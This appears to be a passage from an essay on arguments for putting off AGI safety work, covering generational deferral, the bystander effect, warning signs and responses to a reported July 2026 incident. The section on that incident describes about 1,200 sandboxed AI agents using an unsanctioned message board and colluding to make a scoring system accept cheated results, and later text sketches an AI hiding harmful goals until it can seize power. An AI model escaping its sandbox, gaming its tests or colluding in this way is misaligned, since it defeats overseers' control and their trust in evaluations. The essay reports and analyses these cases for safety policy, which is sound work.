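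Littman is right that an airbag designer needs to know roughly what a car is. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI is already in use, so researchers don't have to choose between studying nothing and studying finished AGI. People also drove for decades without airbags, and engineers learned what to fix from the many deaths. AGI developers may not get the chance to learn that way, because it works only if society survives the early accidents.

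Greater wealth is a weaker reason to wait than greater knowledge. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people in 30 years will be about 81% richer, and a $10 billion programme will take a much smaller share of their income. But governments can borrow to pay for the programme now and leave part of the bill to later taxpayers, so making richer people pay doesn't require delaying the work.

The argument for leaving the problem to later people is sound if they will have enough time, will know things that make the work much easier, and will actually do it. People who make this argument usually give evidence for the second condition and assume the other two.

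### Ten generations that all wait

Suppose the yearly chance of AGI stays at 0.3%. The formula given earlier then gives AGI about a 9% chance of arriving in any 30-year generation that begins without it. Suppose also that each generation starts safety work only if that chance exceeds 10%.

| Generation | Chance that AGI arrives in its time, if it has not arrived before | Chance that AGI has arrived by the end of that time |
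|---|---|---|
| 1st | 9% | 9% |
| 2nd | 9% | 17% |
| 3rd | 9% | 24% |
| 5th | 9% | 36% |
| 10th | 9% | 59% |

Every generation faces the same odds, so the first generation's reason for not acting applies equally to the other nine. Each generation follows its rule correctly and none of them acts, yet AGI will probably arrive within the ten generations, before people have prepared for it.

The result also depends on how far ahead people look. If the first generation looked 36 years ahead, it would see a chance just above 10% and start work. A government that looked only to the end of a five-year term would see a 1.5% chance. The threshold is also hard to defend, because in the earlier cost-per-life example the programme passed the US government's test at a 1 in 5,700 chance of AGI, far below 9%.

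The first generation could reasonably wait if it knew that the second would act. Waiting would then add only 9 percentage points to the chance of meeting AGI unprepared, ignoring the time that preparation takes. So anyone who leaves the work to the next generation should be able to say what will be different by then. The yearly chance of AGI might rise, and in the example it needs to reach only about 0.35% for the next generation to act. Research might also become much cheaper. Without some such change, the work could be put off indefinitely.

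The example matters mainly for people who think AGI is remote. LEAP's median forecast is about a 58% chance that AGI arrives in the next 30 years, which would already put the present generation well above the threshold.

### "It is not my job"

Nobody can work on every serious problem, and people usually achieve more by specialising. Someone who lives in a town with a good fire brigade doesn't need to train as a firefighter, because the brigade has accepted the job and can do it.

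According to Gardiner, people start with responsibilities that they can meet only together, such as keeping a city safe, and delegate them to institutions. If nobody has given an institution the task, or the institution fails, the responsibility returns to individuals. If terrorists wiped out San Francisco's security forces, for example, the city and state governments would have to restore order, and after them the federal government. If all of them failed, people elsewhere in the country would still have some duty to make those institutions work or to replace them. Gardiner doubts that individuals would ever have to arm themselves and patrol the streets, since uncoordinated volunteers would do the job badly.

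Even if AGI safety is everyone's responsibility, not everyone has to work on it. A nurse who thinks nobody is handling the problem doesn't have to retrain as a computer scientist, but she may have a reason to support a politician who would make an agency responsible for it. People who build powerful AI systems have a more direct responsibility, because they help create the risk and know the most about it.

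Some institutions have taken on part of the work. Google DeepMind, for example, has a safety plan, but it leaves new risks from superintelligence to future research. People should find out whether anyone else has accepted that task before they say it is not their job. In his account, Gardiner doesn't say how much each person must do, or how to tell that an institution has failed. The second gap is more serious for AGI than for policing, because a failure to prepare may not be obvious until AGI arrives.

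### "Others are already dealing with it"

The more people already work on a problem, the less one more person usually adds. Cotton-Barratt's rule of thumb is that someone who joins a field of 10,000 people adds a hundredth of what they would have added to a field of 100. This can be a good reason to choose a more neglected problem.

However, that doesn't show the existing effort is large enough. A field can be too small for society's needs and still be a poor choice for a particular person, who may be much better at something else. Governments and large funders can't use this excuse as easily, because they determine how large the field is. If every funder assumes the others are paying, the work may get no money. Psychologists have found that bystanders behave similarly in emergencies.

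Whether to leave the problem to others also depends on what they are doing. Gardiner warns of "shadow solutions", policies that leaders present as protecting future generations but that mainly serve people with power now. His examples include two climate agreements that he considers far too weak. In 2001 the EU's environment commissioner said that negotiators who had rescued the Kyoto agreement could go home and look their children in the eye. Ban Ki-moon, then head of the United Nations, used almost the same words about the Paris agreement in 2015.

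An AI company could likewise have a large safety team that spends its time preventing embarrassing answers from chatbots, which would be useful but would do little to prevent a catastrophe from AGI. People can't tell whether others are dealing with the problem by counting safety teams or published policies. They need to know which dangers the work addresses and whether it is likely to be ready in time.

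### Leaving safety to future AI

A recent version of this reasoning leaves the problem to AI instead of later generations. Some AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of the research needed to make later, more powerful systems safe. They argue that AI can work quickly and in many copies, whereas skilled safety researchers are scarce, and that researchers can learn more from advanced systems than from guesses about them. They also argue that if AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, people working without its help may not keep up. Some in the industry add that a rival would build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for a careful company to have it first.

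AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so it is a more realistic source of help than researchers who haven't been born. But leaving safety work to AI succeeds only if AI speeds up safety research more than the research that brings AGI closer, or if companies hold the latter back. Suppose that when AI becomes a useful researcher, human researchers alone would need ten more years to finish the safety work and six to build AGI. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, the safety work will take a year, but AGI will arrive in about seven months. For the safety work to finish first, AI would have to speed it up at least 1.7 times as much as it speeds up AGI research.

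AI could easily learn to improve capabilities before it learns to assess safety. It has improved fastest on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and developers can measure many gains in capability with benchmarks. It is harder to measure whether a system would remain safe after becoming much more powerful.

Critics also object that people would have to trust the AI that does the safety work. If nobody knows how to make a powerful system behave as intended, the system used to solve that problem may not behave as intended either. It might hide a mistake, or give researchers arguments that sound convincing but are wrong. Defenders can reply that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and that a weaker AI could do the research before anyone builds a dangerous one. Both replies are reasonable for tasks such as finding bugs in software, but less reassuring for a broad claim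 that a new kind of AI is safe, which may be too complicated for people to check.

Even if the plan is good, it requires safety work now. Developers need ways to test an AI system that does research, limit what it can do and detect false results before they rely on it. They also need to decide what to do if the system is not trustworthy enough. A company that does this is dividing the work between people and machines. If it only predicts that future AI will handle safety, it is assuming that AI systems will be better placed to solve the problem, just as others assume later people will be, even though those systems may themselves be the danger.

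### What climate politics adds

Climate researchers have studied deferral for longer than AI researchers have. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) lists 12 arguments people use to justify doing little about climate change without denying it, and sorts them into four groups. Each group has a rough counterpart in debates about AGI.

| Group | Example from climate politics | Counterpart for AGI |
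|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | A British politician objected to closing factories when Britain produces only 1.8% of the world's carbon dioxide | If we stop, a less careful company or country will build it |
| Push solutions that change little | A British minister said he had heard that electric planes were on the horizon | Future AI will solve safety |
| Emphasise the downsides | A German minister warned against letting climate protection endanger jobs | Safety rules will delay cures for diseases |
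| Surrender | A magazine essay said people can't prevent a climate apocalypse | Nobody can slow AI down, so there is no point in trying |

Lamb and colleagues say that such arguments often contain some truth and that people may make them in good faith. For example, climate policy can eliminate jobs, but this argument becomes a form of delay when people ignore the harm of doing nothing. A follow-up by Lamb and Mattila (2025), *Intent in climate delay discourses*, looks for ways to distinguish interest groups that want delay from citizens with legitimate concerns. The same care is necessary with AGI, because a company that fears regulation and a researcher who sees no useful work to do may use identical words.

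The list helps show which step of an argument needs support, but the comparison with AGI has limits. Scientists have measured global warming, identified its cause and shown that cutting emissions would limit it. AGI doesn't exist yet, and experts disagree about the danger and about which safety work would help. Lamb and colleagues describe people who accept the problem but put off dealing with it. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away often disputes the problem itself, so calling that person a delayer assumes the answer to the question under debate.

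Each year of high emissions adds carbon dioxide that later generations can't easily remove. A year without AI safety research doesn't add to the danger in a comparable way, but it leaves less time to do the research if AI keeps becoming more capable.

The excuse that others will go ahead anyway is stronger for AGI than for climate change in one respect. A country that cuts its emissions slightly reduces warming even if nobody else joins in, whereas if one company stops developing AGI, a rival may build much the same system a few months later. But this is only an argument against stopping alone. A company that publishes a better way to test AI systems makes it easier for its rivals to be safe too, even if they do no research of their own.

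## Waiting for a clear warning before acting

Someone can accept responsibility for the risk from AGI and still want to wait for a sign that it is near. Researchers would agree on what would show that AGI is approaching, watch for it, and begin serious safety work when they see it. They wouldn't need to forecast a date, and they would have real systems to study when they started. Governments handle many dangers this way. Officials in a town beside a river, for example, watch the water level and tell people to leave only when it passes a certain mark.

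The town's plan works because engineers know roughly how long the water takes to rise from the mark to the houses. A sign of AGI would also have to come early enough for people to agree that they have seen it and then prepare. If agreement takes three years and preparation takes ten, a sign that comes eight years before AGI is five years too late.

### Etzioni's four canaries

Oren Etzioni, who polled AI researchers about superintelligence in 2016, proposed a list of warning signs of human-level AI in a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air. The forum post *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about…* reprints the article with objections. Etzioni left out the full Turing test because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence. He also left out wins at games such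 as Go because human engineers had done most of the work of framing the problem.

| Sign | What Etzioni wanted to see | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI frames its own learning problems | It decides what to learn, sets targets, collects data and uses feedback, as a learner driver does | Partly. GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and AI does a growing share of AI research, but leading models don't keep learning from experience |
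| Self-driving cars | Driving at a human level, not just limited use on safe routes | Not fully. Driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers, but they work in selected areas with support from staff |
| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, weighing complications and handling unexpected cases about as well as a human doctor | Partly. Chatbots can question patients and suggest diagnoses, but they don't do a doctor's whole job |
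| Limited versions of the Turing test | A substantial conversation on a rich topic | Yes. Ordinary chatbots do this every day |

In 2020 Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa had no answer. He wrote that when AI can't work out what "it" refers to, it is hard to believe that AI is about to take over the world. Chatbots now handle such sentences easily.

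Etzioni expected that once a canary collapsed, people would have "ample time" to design reliable off-switches and decide what AI must never do. ChatGPT came out four years ago and AGI has not arrived, so this canary gave some warning. But Etzioni didn't estimate how many years before AGI any of his signs would appear, so nobody can tell from the list how much time remains. People also disagree about how much of ChatGPT's conversation reflects intelligence and how much reflects training data.

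The forum post agreed that AGI would be close once an AI could frame its own learning problems or work as a doctor. It argued that this was the weakness of Etzioni's plan to wait for such signs, since preparation may take many years, and compared the plan to refusing to fund disease control until a local outbreak is already spreading. A commenter added that safety research can help people choose between different routes to AGI, but only if the results arrive long before developers have committed to one.

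Another forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, argues in the plan's favour that companies can't put fully self-driving cars and AI doctors into general use until they have solved limited versions of the safety problem, so some preparation would come with the signs. Those solutions might not work for AGI, however. Conversation, the first sign to appear, also required the least preparation. A chatbot's mistake is usually less dangerous than a car's, so companies could release chatbots and correct them later.

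### No fire alarm for AGI

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that no event short of AGI itself will make everyone agree that it is time to act. He called such an event a fire alarm. In his view, an alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. It mainly helps by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the danger and knows that the others know, so people can leave the building without worrying that they look foolish.

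Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect no such moment for AGI:

- **Experts can be surprised by their own success.** In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% sure in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.
- **The leading project knows more than everyone else.** A researcher who can't see how to build AGI has learned little about whether another team can.
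- **Research at the frontier always feels difficult.** Companies don't pay experts for work that has become easy, so those experts will find their jobs hard until the end.
- **Every milestone is open to argument.** The first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought.

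The two historical cases show that an expert's prediction that a technology is decades away is weak evidence, but they can't show how often experts are wrong, because Yudkowsky chose them because they were surprising. He acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it really was.

Yudkowsky also described a conference at which well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles like Etzioni's sentence about the trophy. Yudkowsky took their hesitation as a sign that confident talk about distant AGI didn't come from any worked-out model of progress. However, the answer about Winograd schemas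 seems to have been right, so at least one of the researchers could make a short-term prediction, despite their reluctance. A commenter on the reply to Etzioni noted that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, raised the best score from 63% to only 71%.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared the wait for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If AGI depends on a breakthrough that has the same chance of happening each year, people could make no mistakes and still have no warning. AI research is less random than a die, since researchers can measure progress between breakthroughs, but they don't know how many breakthroughs remain.

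Yudkowsky thinks postponing is also a habit. When his institute was short of money, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to do so a year later. He advised anyone who wants to postpone safety research to spend a couple of hours every six months writing down and publishing the best plan they can think of. This would test whether there is really nothing to do yet.

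### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms draws on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then piped harmless smoke into the room through a vent. Some students were alone. Others sat with two actors who shrugged at the smoke and went back to work, according to Academy 4SC's *The Smoky Room Experiment*. In the remaining sessions, three real participants sat together.

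| In the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% of participants |
| One participant and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% of participants |
| Three participants | 3 of 8 groups |

If three people each had an independent 75% chance of reporting the smoke, at least one of them would do so about 98% of the time. The actual rate was 3 in 8, which is what we would expect if each had only a 15% chance. According to the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, participants on their own noticed the smoke in about five seconds, while the first person in a group took more than 20. After four minutes, 75% of the people who were alone had reported it, compared with 12% of the three-person groups. In the groups that never reported it, nobody suggested there was a fire, and some participants thought the air conditioning was leaking.

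Yudkowsky attributes the silence to embarrassment. Each person tries to look calm while checking the others, who also look calm, so everyone concludes that nothing is wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because Latané and Darley found a similar delay among bystanders who couldn't see each other when they heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure. On average, participants who thought nobody else could hear it reacted in less than a third of the time the others took. People may also do less when they think someone else will help.

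Later research supports the bystander effect but also shows its limits. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* notes that the effect has been confirmed many times, and cites a 2011 meta-analysis of 105 studies. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* explains that the same meta-analysis found the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where other people's presence can even make someone more likely to step in. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology* reviews research on security-camera footage of public violence in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, which found that bystanders intervened in just over 90% of incidents and that larger groups were better at calming the violence.

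*Willingness to help*, a Spanish survey about violence against women by their partners, found a weak version of the effect. It asked some respondents to imagine being the only witness and others to imagine that more people were present. The second group rated a bystander's responsibility slightly lower, at 5.14 against 5.45, but was not significantly less willing to call the police. The survey measured stated intentions, which may differ from what people would do.

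Before a catastrophe, evidence about AGI is likely to resemble the smoke in the 1968 experiment more than a street fight, because people can disagree about whether it shows any danger. But the students had a few minutes among strangers, while governments have years to investigate, and some people have the job of raising the alarm. The experiment makes Yudkowsky's explanation of inaction plausible, but it doesn't show how strongly the same behavior affects AI policy.

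Katja Grace (2021), who has run surveys of AI researchers with AI Impacts, doubts that people need a fire alarm. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, participants who sat with calm actors stayed in the room even though a real alarm was ringing. She also points out that people have taken several risks seriously without one decisive event. Concern about genetic engineering began with a few scientists and grew until researchers held a conference on its safety. Several governments banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a 1976 scientific report, which was written because some people were already worried. Grace expects concern about AGI to grow unevenly too, as evidence accumulates and some people risk embarrassment by speaking first. If she is right, people can still respond to the risk without a fire alarm, though more slowly.

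### Noticing problems and adapting

Dileep George, the researcher who compared LLMs to airships, argued in a podcast interview that AGI will develop gradually, and that people will notice the problems it causes and adapt to them. He doesn't ask for one decisive sign either, and he wants to keep AI as a tool that serves people. Aviation shows how well adapting to problems can work. Early flying was very dangerous, but investigators studied each crash, manufacturers corrected the faults, and flying became one of the safest ways to travel.

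Steven Byrnes agrees with George about much of the technology but not about this. He replied that people often fail to solve problems that have been obvious and severe for years. His examples were the Russian invasion of Ukraine, the risks of nuclear war and a far deadlier pandemic, climate change, strongmen who undermine democracy, and cancer. Each remains unsolved for a reason that might also apply to AGI. Ukraine faces an opponent who works against every solution. People who burn fossil fuels don't bear most of the harm. Cancer is hard to cure even though researchers have plenty of patients to study.

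Byrnes admits that he picked these cases to make his point. They refute the claim that people reliably solve any problem once it is obvious, but they don't show how often people fail. Such a list leaves out solved problems like smallpox, which was also obvious and severe before health workers eradicated it. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to choose the problems before knowing how they turned out. People have also adapted successfully in many ways to problems that still count as unsolved. Doctors now cure many cancers, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. George could accept every example and still expect people to manage AI fairly well.

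Byrnes has better arguments about how much time people will have. George believes he is laying the foundations of AGI now, yet hardly any politicians follow his papers. Byrnes thinks a new method might become able to permanently escape human control only a couple of years after it first causes problems obvious to everyone, or possibly at the same time. Gradual progress before those problems appear would not help people who wait for them before reacting.

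He also argues that danger can grow without causing steadily worse incidents. People who plan a coup usually wait until they expect to win, so a country may not see a series of weak attempts first. An AI with harmful goals could likewise cooperate until it had enough power to succeed. And if small incidents do come first, people may fix only those. In early 2020, when Covid cases were growing exponentially, some commentators compared the deaths so far with deaths from flu and saw little reason to worry.

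### The warning shot of 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face gives both sides some evidence. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills and had put each one in a separate sandbox. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that about 1,200 of them still used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. They worked together for days to make the scoring system accept cheated results.

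OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. At least one agent refused to take part and called another agent's actions malicious.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and responded to it. On 18 August, five weeks after the incident, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its most advanced training now runs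 without live internet access and that a central system can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That system is close to the off-switch that Etzioni expected people to design once the warnings came.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the model did not meet the company's standards in tests of whether it behaves as intended.

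On 12 November, nonprofit groups sued OpenAI and four other developers to block further work on the most advanced AI (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit*, November 2026). Four days later, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, November 2026).

This case supports George's view fairly well. Unlike Byrnes's coup plotters, the agents did not wait until they could succeed permanently. They misbehaved in a way that people noticed, the damage was recoverable, and within months the company changed how it works. It also gave up a planned release, which is a bigger sacrifice than issuing a statement of concern. But the break-in did not cause all of this. The second pause followed a different incident, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results.

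OpenAI also continued development, releasing GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and the first covered only part of the company's training. That first pause came before the September lapse, so the earlier response had not been enough to keep every model contained. Cutting off internet access addresses the kind of failure OpenAI had just seen, but it isn't evidence that a more capable model would have acceptable goals.

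The break-in failed as a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because LeCun and Ng still dismissed the danger of extinction afterwards. But OpenAI, California and the nonprofits acted without waiting for them to agree, as Grace would expect. Nobody can yet tell whether the response was large enough. If preparation takes ten years and began with this warning, LEAP's median forecast implies roughly a 25% chance that AGI arrives before it is finished.

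### Building an alarm in advance

Grace points out that someone has to design a fire alarm, deciding beforehand how much smoke should set it off and what people must do when it rings. Deciding in advance lets that person be cautious without embarrassment, and the people who later obey the alarm don't have to look frightened. In another experiment she describes, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, but left quickly when someone in an official-looking vest told them to go. She suggests choosing measurable AI benchmarks in advance, deciding which precautions should follow when they are reached, and giving someone the authority to enforce those precautions.

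This is a better version of waiting than Etzioni's, because it doesn't depend on everyone interpreting the evidence the same way. For example, if agents under test break into another organisation's computers, a rule might require their developer to suspend similar tests until outside investigators have reported. Such a rule will sometimes stop harmless work, which is acceptable for a short suspension but harder to justify for a long ban.

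Waiting for a warning also requires a reliable way to detect one. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so the July break-in was not an isolated case. OpenAI decided how much access to give for the investigation of the break-in. A commenter in the forum thread *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. If companies won't grant it, the commenter argued, lawmakers should consider requiring investigations of any incident above a set level of severity.

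People would have to do much of this work before the next warning, including choosing thresholds, training investigators and preparing safety measures. Even then, a rule written after the July 2026 incident would be most useful against similar incidents. An AI that behaved well in every test while it gained power would not trigger the rule, so researchers would still have to look for ways to detect that danger before it caused an incident.
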